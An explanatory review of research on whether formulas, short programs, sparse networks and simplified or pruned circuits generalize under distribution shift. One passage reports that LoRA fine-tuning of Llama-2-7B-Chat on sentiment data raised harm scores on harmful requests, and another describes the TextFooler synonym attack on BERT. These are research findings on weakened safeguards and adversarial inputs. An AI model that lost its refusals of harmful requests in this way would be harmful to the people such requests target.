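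The formula's error was 28% higher than the network's on the training halos but 37% lower on the dense ones. Since the formula came from the network, its advantage under distribution shift didn't depend on extra labels or on people choosing better inputs.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the symbolic form. The network received the halos' velocities, which the formula ignores, so the formula may have done better partly because it uses fewer inputs. The formula also fits the training data less closely. A smaller network trained only on masses and distances would be a better comparison. The result comes from one dataset and one way of splitting it.

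### Compact formulas that fail outside the data

Formulas often extrapolate badly. *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression* (Gaba, 2026) describes a 2022 competition in which 13 symbolic regression systems fitted data with x between −15 and 15. The organizers tested the formulas on x between 15 and 40. Most had a negative R², so they predicted worse than a constant equal to the average of the test values.

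Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression*, measured how often symbolic regression systems find the true formula. They generated 255 data points from each of 144 known formulas and counted a formula as recovered if the system's answer was algebraically equivalent to it, up to a constant. PySR, which searches through formulas directly, recovered just over 45%. The best of five pretrained transformer systems recovered 31% when the inputs came from the range used in its pretraining, and fewer otherwise.

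A system can fit the data well without recovering the formula. Of the pretrained systems, one called E2E was the most accurate on new points from the training range, but it recovered almost none of the formulas. When the true law was F = qE, the force on a charge q in an electric field E, one of its answers was

F ≈ 1.01qE + 0.002q⁴ + 0.002E³.

At q = E = 1, this formula is only 1.4% too high. But at q = E = 100, it gives 212,100 when the true force is 10,000, because the q⁴ term dominates. A straight-line extrapolation from q = E = 1 would give 199, which is far too low but misses by much less. An incorrect formula can therefore extrapolate worse than a network whose output grows only linearly outside its training data.

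Among formulas that fit about equally well, simpler ones seem to extrapolate better. *Synthesizing Physics Formulae with Transformers* (2026) rewrote each formula in a training set in an equivalent but more compact form, then trained a transformer on that set to output formulas. The transformer's formulas were shorter than those of earlier transformers trained on formulas, and they extrapolated substantially better. All these systems output formulas, so the difference can't come from the explicit form.

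*Iterated Agent for Symbolic Regression* (2025) found a similar result when it fitted formulas to particle physics data at energy scales of 2 to 5 GeV and tested them at 100 GeV. PySR sometimes fitted the training data better than the paper's own method, but it did so with deeply nested expressions that had much larger errors at 100 GeV. However, the paper selected each method's best formula using the 100 GeV data.

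With real data, it is hard to know whether the search has found the right law. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues, 2026) points out that many models can predict equally well, and that their number grows with the noise in the data. Someone still has to check the formula against physical theory, though this is easier than checking a network.

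### Transformers that extend to longer inputs

Length generalization means working correctly on inputs longer than any in training. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, manage it on some tasks and fail on others. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that the outcome depends on whether a short program written in a language suited to transformers can solve the task.

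RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. A RASP-L program can transform every symbol in a sequence separately, or let each position collect information from earlier positions that meet some condition. It can't use loops. It can compare positions and move to the next or previous one, but can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

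Under the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length, its solution must be a simple RASP-L program, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits the data but fails on longer inputs. This resembles the preference for short descriptions in minimum description length (MDL), with RASP-L as the language.

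Zhou and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on seven tasks. They could write simple RASP-L programs for four: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a sequence without repeated symbols. The transformers generalized on all four. For example, a transformer trained on counts of up to 50 numbers was nearly perfect on counts of 100. The researchers found no simple program for addition, for copying with repeated symbols, or for parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones), and the transformers failed to generalize on these.

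Changing a task's format changed the results as the conjecture predicts. In ordinary addition, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the last digits of the input. Zhou and colleagues had the model write the answer in reverse and added markers to match up the digits, which allows a much shorter program. Most models trained on more than 40 digits then solved 50-digit problems with the longest possible carries, while models that wrote the answer in the usual order failed. The models that used the usual order also generalized once the training data included many long carries, which rule out programs that handle only short ones.

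When models wrote down a running result for parity, every model trained on lengths up to 40 worked perfectly at length 50. But writing out intermediate steps made the model worse at finding the most frequent symbol. Those steps seem natural to people, but producing them takes a longer RASP-L program than the original task does. Forcing a model to work in a way that people can follow can therefore hurt its generalization.

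Another experiment tested generalization at a fixed length. A transformer had to decide whether all of 20 bits were 1, after training on inputs whose last five bits were always 1. It was 100% accurate on test inputs whose only zeros were among those five, even though it could have learned to ignore them in training. In RASP-L, checking every earlier bit for a zero takes one line, and ignoring five of them takes extra code. Zhou and colleagues report that simple fully connected networks do not show this result, so the favourable bias comes from the transformer's architecture.

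### What the formal results guarantee

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture. They considered an idealized learner that sees the correct outputs for all inputs up to length n/2. From the transformers Tₙ that fit them perfectly, it picks one that nearly minimizes a complexity measure R:

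R(Tₙ) ≤ 1/n + the lowest R of any fitting transformer.

R includes the number of layers, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. If a program in C-RASP, a formally defined relative of RASP-L based on counting, solves the task, then Tₙ is correct on all inputs up to length n once n is large enough. The proof works because the limit on R leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms, and each wrong one eventually makes a mistake on some training input.

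The theorem doesn't directly apply to real training, which uses a sample of inputs and a different measure of complexity. But its predictions matched the behaviour of trained transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 simple formal languages. The models trained on lengths up to 50, and the final test used lengths from 101 to 150. The models generalized on the 13 languages with a known C-RASP program and failed on the other four.

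One of the languages the transformer failed on consists of strings of a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e is b. No C-RASP program can recognize these strings, though an ordinary program can do so by reading from left to right and remembering one bit. In earlier work, LSTM recurrent networks had performed well on all 17 languages. So the transformer failed because of its architecture, and an equally opaque network with a better-suited architecture can succeed.

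The theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be. According to *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, they may have to be impractically long even if training always finds the simplest fitting rule. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that for C-RASP programs with two levels of nested counting, no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from the size of the program. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether any two of these programs are equivalent, by comparing them on all strings up to that length. They show that equivalence is undecidable by encoding equations for which no general solution method exists. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, a sufficient length does exist, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the transformer.

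These limits apply equally to a learner that outputs a readable C-RASP program, so making the learned rule explicit doesn't remove the need for long training examples.

### Short programs inside ordinary networks

The conjecture is about which tasks transformers generalize on, and a network could succeed without computing anything like the short program. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) studied small transformers trained in the standard way. They translated each one into a very long program, then removed every part they could while keeping its outputs the same on at least 90% of inputs.

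Converting transformers that had not been forced to be interpretable into programs produced a short program for all eight algorithmic tasks on which they generalized to longer inputs. It also did so for nine of the 14 formal languages on which they generalized to longer inputs, but for none of the tasks or languages on which they didn't. A four-layer transformer that found the most frequent symbol became a program of 16,201,616 lines, which the researchers reduced to three.

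The link between readability and generalization may be weaker than it looks. The comparison between programs and networks used inputs up to length 150, although the networks had trained only on shorter ones. A network that behaves erratically on long inputs is hard to match with a short program, even if such a program describes its behavior within the training range. And for five languages, the network generalized but the method found no short program, either because none existed or because the method missed it.

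### What an explicit program adds

None of these experiments identifies a task on which only an explicit program or formula carries over. Where ordinary transformers fail, a change in architecture or format often helps. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), for example, repeated the same layers, with the number of repetitions depending on the problem. This added the loop that RASP-L lacks and improved length generalization on copying, parity and addition. The designers did not give the network a program, but they had to know that repeating a step would solve the task.

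An explicit program can still be more reliable on very large inputs. Zhou and colleagues expect a transformer to lose some accuracy on much longer inputs even when it has learned roughly the right algorithm, because its weights and calculations are imprecise. A correct breadth-first search has no such errors and works until the computer runs out of memory.

People can also check an explicit program or formula at sizes they can't test. Someone who knows the physics can see that the q⁴ term doesn't belong in the formula for the electric force, and a mathematician can prove that breadth-first search finds a shortest path on every finite map. The undecidability result means that no automatic method can check every program this way, even in a language as limited as C-RASP, but people can still prove that a particular program is correct.

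## Does making a network sparse change its behaviour on shifted data?

Programs and formulas are sparse as well as readable, because each step uses only a few quantities. Researchers can also make an ordinary network sparse, in either its weights or its activations.

Neither restriction limits which inputs the network receives. The guarantee in Aaronson and colleagues' theorem applies to rules that depend on few input features, but a pruned network can still use nearly all of them. If 1,000 units each read 1,000 pixels and pruning removes 90% of the connections at random, each pixel still feeds about 100 units. A sparse network can therefore usually use a background cue, and only experiments can show whether it does.

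### What pruning loses

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least. The gradual version starts by training the full network. At intervals, it sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, then continues training so that the remaining weights can compensate. It stops pruning when the network reaches the target sparsity.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, gradually pruned ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs. They trained 30 networks at each level of sparsity. Average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.0% with 70% of the weights removed, and to 72.6% with 90% removed. At 90% sparsity, accuracy on 637 classes changed significantly more or less than the average. Storing each weight in 8 bits, which shrinks a network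 without removing connections, caused such a change in only 119 classes.

The researchers then looked for individual images that pruning affects. For each test image, they compared the most common answer among the unpruned networks with the most common answer among the pruned ones. At 90% sparsity, the two differed on about 10% of the images. Even the unpruned networks classified only 40% of these images correctly. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label and that 44% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab. Both figures were 9% for the other images.

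Pruning also made the networks more sensitive to distribution shift. On ImageNet-C, which adds distortions such as blur and fog to the test images, the network with 90% of its weights removed had 40% lower accuracy than the unpruned network on images with shot noise (a grainy speckle) and 8% lower accuracy on images with altered brightness. Its accuracy was also 5% lower on undistorted images, which could explain most of the brightness result but not the shot-noise result.

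Hooker and colleagues suggest that much of a network's extra capacity goes into features for unusual examples. If so, pruning could make a network rely more on a shortcut. In Waterbirds, the background usually predicts the type of bird, and the rare images are the ones where it doesn't. A network that lost its features for rare images first would be left relying on the background.

Pruning doesn't automatically make a network easier to explain. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tested four pruning methods at up to 95% sparsity on medical images that included many rare conditions. Whether explanations of the networks' predictions stayed stable and faithful depended mainly on the pruning method. Methods that use gradients to choose which weights to remove did better under heavy pruning.

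### Lottery tickets

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019, a large network contains a small subnetwork that could have learned the task on its own from the same starting weights. Researchers look for such a subnetwork, called a winning ticket, as follows:

1. Record the network's random starting weights, then train it.
2. Remove a fixed share of the remaining weights, starting with those closest to zero.
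3. Reset the surviving weights to their starting values and train the subnetwork.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network is sparse enough.

If each round of pruning removes a share p of the remaining weights, the sparsity after r rounds is 1 − (1 − p)ʳ. In *Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts*, Desai, Zhan and Aly (2019) removed 35% of the remaining weights in each of 20 rounds, which leaves about one weight in 5,500.

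They trained networks to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews in five categories, such as books and electronics. They then took the pattern of surviving connections from one category and retrained it on another. Patterns from books and electronics lost three to five points in the new category at sparsities up to 90%. Patterns from CDs did better than patterns found in the new category, even above 99% sparsity. Starting the weights from their original values or from new random ones made little difference up to about 90% sparsity.

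This experiment shows that the same pattern of connections can suit several kinds of text. But Desai and colleagues retrained every network on the new category before testing it, so they didn't measure how a sparse model behaves under distribution shift.

In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) compared six pruning methods on five image networks, at sparsities from 50% to 95%. They trained the networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and then tested them on CIFAR-10-C, a shifted version with 15 kinds of distortion.

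| Method | How it produces a sparse network | Accuracy on distorted images, compared with the dense network |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the network, prunes it once, then trains it a little more | Lower, especially at high sparsity |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | Prunes at intervals during training | Lower, especially at high sparsity |
| Weight rewinding | Follows the lottery ticket procedure, but resets weights to their values early in training | Moderately higher |
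| Learning-rate rewinding | Keeps the trained weights, but restarts the schedule for the size of weight updates after each round | Moderately higher |
| Edge-popup | Leaves the random starting weights unchanged and learns which ones to remove | Higher, often by more |
| Biprop | Works like edge-popup, but gives the remaining weights only two possible values | Higher, often by more |

With the same network and the same share of weights removed, the pruning method determined whether sparsity helped or hurt. Edge-popup and biprop sometimes raised accuracy on distorted images while slightly lowering it on clean ones. These networks improved in both relative and effective robustness, so their advantage can't come from better accuracy on clean images. But at high sparsity, the gains depended on starting with a large enough network.

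The trend also held for distortions outside the benchmark. When Diffenderfer and colleagues added wave patterns of many frequencies to the images, edge-popup and biprop cut the error rate by up to 50 percentage points on some patterns, while fine-tuning and gradual pruning raised it by up to 10 points on others.

The researchers could not explain why only some methods help, but one possible explanation is that the methods train networks differently. Each round of rewinding is another full training run. Learning-rate rewinding carries the weights over between rounds, so they receive several times the usual training. Training a dense network on the same repeated schedule would show how much of the gain comes from sparsity. Edge-popup differs even more from ordinary training because it never adjusts the weights.

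Size also contributed to the score of Diffenderfer and colleagues' best single network. It was a large network with 96% of its weights removed, and it scored 91.2% on the distorted images, over two points more than a well-known dense network trained with the same data augmentation. But the two had different architectures, and the pruned one was larger before pruning.

Ayle, Rachwan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness and Anomaly Detection of Sparse Neural Networks*, found a smaller effect. They applied eight pruning methods, including edge-popup and a form of weight rewinding, to one network, ResNet-18. Most methods roughly preserved its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C without improving it.

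In another experiment, they started from a trained dense network that scored 66.2% on the distorted images and used edge-popup to remove half its weights without changing the rest. The resulting subnetwork scored 70.0% when they chose which weights to keep using images with added random noise, and 64.5% when they chose them to make the network uncertain about unfamiliar images. The noisy images gave information about distortions that the dense network's training lacked, and training a dense network on them might have helped as much.

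### Robust tickets in a language model

In BERT, a pretrained language model, the effect of sparsity also depends on how researchers choose which weights to remove. In *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022) tested BERT against TextFooler, a program that replaces important words with synonyms until the model changes its answer. They searched for "robust tickets" by learning which weights to remove while an adversary altered the inputs, then trained the remaining weights on the task in the usual way.

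The table shows accuracy under attack. For the last column, the researchers kept the robust ticket's pretrained weights, set the rest to random values instead of zero, and trained the resulting dense network for ten epochs instead of three.

| Task and share of weights removed | Full BERT | Ordinary ticket | Robust ticket | Dense network with the ticket's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB), 20% | 12.2% | 7.2% | 55.6% | 18.6% |
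| News topics (AG News), 40% | 14.9% | 11.0% | 28.5% | 24.6% |
| Film review sentences (SST-2), 30% | 5.0% | 4.1% | 26.7% | 27.5% |

Ordinary tickets were less robust than the full model on every task. Robust tickets were much more robust than the full model, and their accuracy on unaltered text was within about one point of its accuracy. But when Zheng and colleagues removed the adversary from the search, accuracy under attack fell below the full model's, so sparsity alone did not help. On SST-2 sparsity wasn't necessary either, because the dense network in the last column did just as well. On IMDB, however, the sparse network was far better.

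As Zheng and colleagues removed more weights, the robustness of their tickets first rose and then fell, and it fell faster than accuracy on unaltered text. At very high sparsity, robust tickets were no better than ordinary ones.

### One network, two shifts, opposite results

Pruning can improve a network's performance under one shift and worsen it under another. In experiments by Ayle and colleagues, almost all the pruning methods helped against an attack that limits the change to each pixel, but they did not help against one that limits the total change to the image.

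In *When Layers Play the Lottery, all Tickets Win at Initialization*, Jordao, de Araújo and colleagues (2023) found the same with naturally collected photographs. They removed two-layer blocks before training, choosing them by a score that estimates each block's importance from the random starting weights. They trained the shortened networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on distorted images and on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected set of photographs. The table shows the change in accuracy from the full network, in percentage points.

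| Network | Blocks removed | Distorted images | New photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32 | 1 | +1.13 | 0.00 |
| ResNet32 | 3 | −0.05 | −1.15 |
| ResNet32 | 4 | +1.61 | −0.65 |
| ResNet56 | 3 | +0.59 | +0.70 |
| ResNet56 | 4 | +3.73 | +1.75 |
| ResNet56 | 5 | −0.16 | +0.70 |
| ResNet56 | 12 | +1.98 | −1.95 |

ResNet56 with 12 blocks removed gained about two points on the distorted images and lost about two on the new photographs. Removing three or four blocks from ResNet32 slightly raised its accuracy on the original test set, so poorer learning doesn't explain its losses on the shifted data. Jordao and colleagues found no pattern in the negative results. They don't report how much the figures vary between training runs, so some of the differences may be noise.

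These results say more about depth than about sparsity. Removing a block before training leaves a shallower network whose remaining layers are all dense.

All these experiments are also limited as tests of shortcuts, because noise, synonyms and new photographs make the task harder but don't reverse a spurious cue the way the Waterbirds test set does. Zheng and colleagues cite one earlier study that found that compressed language models overfit to examples a shortcut can solve, and another that found that even networks that rely on spurious correlations contain subnetworks that don't. A developer would still need a way to recognize such a subnetwork, and as Teney and colleagues argued, the original training data can't provide one.

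### Sparse activations and monosemantic features

Activation sparsity is closer than weight sparsity to what people usually want from an interpretable network. If only a few units respond to each image, each unit is more likely to be monosemantic, meaning it responds to only one concept. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether monosemantic features also make a classifier more robust.

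They started with a ResNet-18 network trained without labels by contrastive learning, which gives two distorted copies of a picture similar features and different pictures different ones. To make the features sparser, they used two methods. Non-negative contrastive learning repeats the training with a rule that no feature may be negative. Most features are then zero for any given image, and each one responds almost entirely to images of a single class. The other method, a sparse autoencoder, leaves the original network unchanged. It learns to convert the network's features f(x) into a sparse list z(x) and back:

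z(x) = topK(W_enc(f(x) − b_pre) + b_enc), f̂(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_pre.

The topK step keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weight matrices W and the offsets b to bring the reconstruction f̂(x) as close as possible to f(x).

Zhang and colleagues then froze each set of features and trained a linear classifier on it, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet in which they had replaced some labels with random wrong ones.

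| Share of wrong training labels | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

The three sets of features were almost equally good with clean labels, but when 90% of the labels were wrong, the non-negative features led by 13.7 points. Learning is still possible at that level because the wrong labels are spread over 99 classes, so within each class of image the correct label is about 11 times as common as any particular wrong one.

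However, the label-noise experiment measures how well a classifier avoids memorizing random errors, not how it handles distribution shift. Only the training labels were wrong, and the test images came from the same distribution as the training images. A spurious cue differs from random errors because it predicts the training labels consistently. A monosemantic "water" feature might even make the background rule easier to learn.

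Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on clean images and tested them on images with random noise and on images with more realistic changes. Both kinds of sparse features outperformed ordinary ones, and under random noise the advantage grew as the noise became stronger. These results support a benefit under some shifts, but they don't show whether monosemanticity caused it. A control with features that were equally sparse but still mixed several concepts would help separate the effect of monosemanticity from that of sparsity.

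The paper's theoretical explanation is less convincing. It considers two concepts with strengths x₁ and x₂, a label that depends on which is stronger, and a network with room for only one feature. The monosemantic feature is x₁ and the polysemantic one is x₁ − x₂. To measure how well a feature separates the two classes, the paper uses

J = Δμ / (σ₀σ₁),

where Δμ is the distance between the class averages, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations within each class. The polysemantic feature has the higher J with clean labels, but the monosemantic one overtakes it once at least 25% of the labels are wrong.

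That reversal depends on the choice of measure. Doubling a feature doubles Δμ and quadruples σ₀σ₁, so J halves, even though rescaling a feature doesn't change what a linear classifier can separate. Dividing Δμ by √(σ₀σ₁) instead removes this dependence on scale, and the polysemantic feature then keeps the higher score at every noise rate below 50%. This is expected because x₁ − x₂ determines the label exactly and x₁ alone does not.

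Zhang and colleagues also report a preliminary result for language models. Developers often adapt a model with LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction made of two narrow matrices, A and B. The paper's version, MonoLoRA, sets negative values to zero at each step of the correction:

LoRA: y = W₀x + ABx

MonoLoRA: y = W₀x + σ(Aσ(Bσ(x))), where σ(v) = max(v, 0).

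The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, to classify the sentiment of film review sentences. They then gave it harmful requests, which are very different from the fine-tuning data, and had another model score the answers for harm. The average score rose from 4.83 to 7.90 with LoRA but fell to 3.53 with MonoLoRA. MonoLoRA also classified the reviews more accurately (94.8% compared with 92.8%). After fine-tuning on general instructions, the harm scores were nearly equal (6.12 and 6.04). Scores from a second model showed only small differences in both cases. The researchers measured sparsity rather than monosemanticity, and MonoLoRA also makes LoRA's correction to the model nonlinear, which could have changed the results.

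Attention, which a language model uses to draw on earlier words, can also be sparse. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) trained small models on children's stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. Models that gave weight only to the most relevant earlier words had about the same loss there as a model that gave some weight to every earlier word.

### Transformers with almost no connections

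Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made language models sparse so that people could understand them. They trained transformers on Python code, and after each update they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually lowered the number of entries they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Activations are also mildly sparse, with about one in four non-zero.

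To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could still do the task when the activation of each unit outside the circuit was replaced with its average value. At a similar overall loss, circuits from sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. A small circuit size does not establish that the pruned circuit faithfully reflects the full model.

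Individual connections are also easier to understand in sparse models, though most remain unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for when that weight matters. The rules held up for 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. They were tested on new text from the same distribution as the text used to write them.

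This interpretability reduces capability. For a network of fixed size, removing more weights gives smaller circuits but a higher loss. Making the network wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant reduces both circuit size and loss, but takes much more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, and they don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models.

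One of their circuits shows how a sparse model can fail on shifted data. The model must close a list with either one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. This works for short lists, but the average falls as a list gets longer. In a simplified version, a nested list with two opening brackets among 100 words and symbols averages 0.02, while a flat list with one among ten averages 0.1, so the longer list looks less nested than the shorter one.

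Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the sparse model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar capability failed in the same way. In this case, weight sparsity made a bad rule visible but didn't prevent the model from learning it. A developer who saw the circuit could add long lists to the training data, but any improvement would come from the developer's correction rather than from sparsity itself, and the same data would probably help a dense model too.

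A single task can't show whether sparse and dense models generally behave alike out of distribution. Gao and colleagues compare circuit sizes at equal loss, but they don't systematically compare accuracy on shifted data. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained transformers to predict steps in computer-checked proofs, with between 0% and 90% of their weights set to zero, and compared the size of their circuits on a broader distribution of problems. These models would suit a test of accuracy on shifted data. A brief literature search found no study that compares the out-of-distribution accuracy of weight-sparse and dense language models at equal loss, though one may exist.

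A fair comparison would match the two models' losses, train both on the same text, and include tasks in which a simple cue works during training but fails afterwards. The text needs to be the same because a sparse model needs far more computation to reach the same loss, and if it also sees more text along the way, the extra text could improve its performance on shifted data.

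## If an opaque model is simplified after training, does the simple version generalize in the same way?

People use a model trained under an interpretability constraint directly, so it needs to generalize well. When people simplify a finished model, they usually keep using the original and study the simple version to learn how the original works. The simple version therefore needs to give the same answers as the original on new data. If it performs better than the original on that data, it is as misleading as if it performed worse.

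Suppose a network trained on Waterbirds relies mainly on the bird, while a simple version of it relies only on the background. The two would agree on about 95% of images with the same mix of backgrounds as the training set. But a developer who used the simple version to predict the network's behavior would wrongly expect the network to fail on water birds over land.

### Bracket models with fewer dimensions

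Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers on strings of 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models had to choose the right closing bracket when its partner was at least ten positions back. They made no mistakes on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training with other bracket types. They were nearly perfect on new patterns and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting.

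An attention head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position, and takes most of its information from the positions that match best. In these models, a head in the second layer used this to find the most recent unclosed bracket. Each query and key is a list of 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues simplified this head in three ways:

- Dimensionality reduction keeps only the few directions along which the queries and keys vary most in a sample of 1,000 training strings.
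- Clustering sorts the queries and keys from the same sample into groups, and replaces each one with the average of its nearest group.
- One-hot attention makes the head take information from the best-matching position only.

With four dimensions, the simplified model gave the same answer as the original on nearly 100% of strings with familiar patterns, but the two often disagreed on new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly. Clustering also matched the original less well on new patterns and deeper nesting. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model did poorly at nesting depths 11 and 12, where the original still worked. One-hot attention matched the original closely except on deeply nested strings, where it was slightly more accurate than the original.

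The strongest directions seem to encode coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which are often enough to match brackets in familiar strings. The original model also used finer distinctions, but the simplification discarded them because they account for little of the variation in the training strings. Friedman and colleagues suggest that adding more deeply nested strings to the sample might narrow the gap, but a developer would need to know in advance which shift to expect.

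"Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models" found a similar gap in larger transformers that predicted the next character of Java code. When one attention head at a time was simplified, the simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest on words that had already appeared in the function. With one head reduced from 64 dimensions to 16, the two models agreed 75% of the time on such words in Java, and as little as 61% in the other languages. That head seems to copy earlier words, which requires precise matching. But how faithful a simplification is can depend on the kind of shift. There was no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code gives other clues about which bracket comes next.

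### One model, many subnetworks

Pruning a finished model adds another difficulty, because different subnetworks can score equally well on the data used to choose them. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One shortcut is to answer yes when the sentences share most of their words, but this fails on pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor".

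The researchers pruned attention heads from the same trained model 12 times, using different random seeds. They left the remaining weights unchanged and chose which heads to remove so that each subnetwork reproduced the full model's predictions. With half of the heads removed, every subnetwork scored within about three points of the full model on ordinary sentence pairs, but accuracy on one test where the shortcut fails ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. With 70% removed, almost all of the subnetworks failed almost every such test, though they still scored 74–76% on ordinary pairs.

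Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, and several of them link repeated words. The full model had learned to overcome the shortcut by adding further heads that build on these nine. Pruning on ordinary sentences removes the additional heads first, because processing those sentences rarely requires them. Searching for the smallest adequate subnetwork in effect imposes a strong simplicity bias on a model that had learned something more complex.

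Removing the nine heads from the full model doesn't fix its reliance on the shortcut either. Accuracy on the difficult pairs drops sharply because the other heads depend on the nine heads' output.

### Two rules for choosing a pronoun

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tests the method that Gao and colleagues used to extract circuits from weight-sparse transformers. The method gives each unit an on-off switch, then adjusts the switches, without changing the weights, to reduce both task error and the number of units left on.

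Drori trained small weight-sparse models on simple stories. In one task, the model had to finish a sentence with "him" or "her", matching the gender of the first name. Drori pruned using only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders. Two rules give the right answer on all of these prompts, but they disagree when the names have the same gender:

| Prompt | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name |
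|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" (opposite genders, used for pruning) | him | him |
| "when leo went to the shop, peter urged" (same gender, not used for pruning) | him | her |

When the only options were "him" and "her", the unpruned model assigned the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender ones. Drori then pruned this model 100 times, changing only the initial switch settings and the order of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit's loss was below 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of at least 86% for the right pronoun.

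Many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts because they had retained only the rule based on the second name. Other runs produced circuits that behaved quite differently on the same prompts, and the pruning data could not show which circuits were faithful.

Drori concludes that the full model must have been using the first name, since the other rule would have failed on same-gender prompts. That is probably right about the model's main rule, but the second name may also have some influence, given the eight-point difference between the two kinds of prompt. Pruning may therefore have kept a minor part of the computation and discarded the main part. Either way, someone who read one of these circuits would expect the model to fail on same-gender prompts, where it usually succeeds.

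### How pruning can create a circuit

Drori also pruned a model for a nonsensical task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". A circuit of about 30 units did this with a loss below 0.05, or more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 units for a similar loss. The larger size is slightly reassuring, but 30 units is still small for a task we wouldn't expect the model to have learned.

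Choosing which parts of a network to delete can create new behaviour, even if the remaining weights don't change. Edge-popup, for example, finds good image classifiers in networks with random weights by choosing which connections to keep.

Drori also compared individual units before and after pruning. One unit responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned circuit. In another circuit, an attention head gave equal weight to every word, although it had focused on the name in the full model. This circuit still worked because pruning had left only units that respond strongly to names, so the other words contributed almost nothing.

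Layer normalization, which rescales a network's activations to a standard size, may cause part of the problem. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so the final rescaling amplifies the contributions of the few remaining units. When Drori fixed the scale at the full model's values, the circuits needed many more units to reach the same loss. Fixing the scale improved generalization to same-gender prompts for the model with 89% and 81% accuracy, but made it worse for a smaller model. Drori warns that luck in choosing the pruning settings may explain the difference.

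Drori also changed the original procedure by setting each deleted unit's activation to zero instead of its average, because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later wrote that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but that these would have needed about 100 units for a task as simple as choosing between "he" and "she". According to *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, another LessWrong post, the choice of replacement value partly determines which task the circuit is solving. Drori's results therefore don't show that the circuits Gao and colleagues published are wrong.

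The replies to Drori's post were mostly supportive. One commenter found the evidence about changed roles very clear but was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite. Another had seen similar effects in related work, and explained that a search that deletes many units at once can pick deletions whose effects cancel in just the right way. This commenter proposed a stricter test, which a circuit passes only if it works no matter which of the unselected units an adversary deletes.

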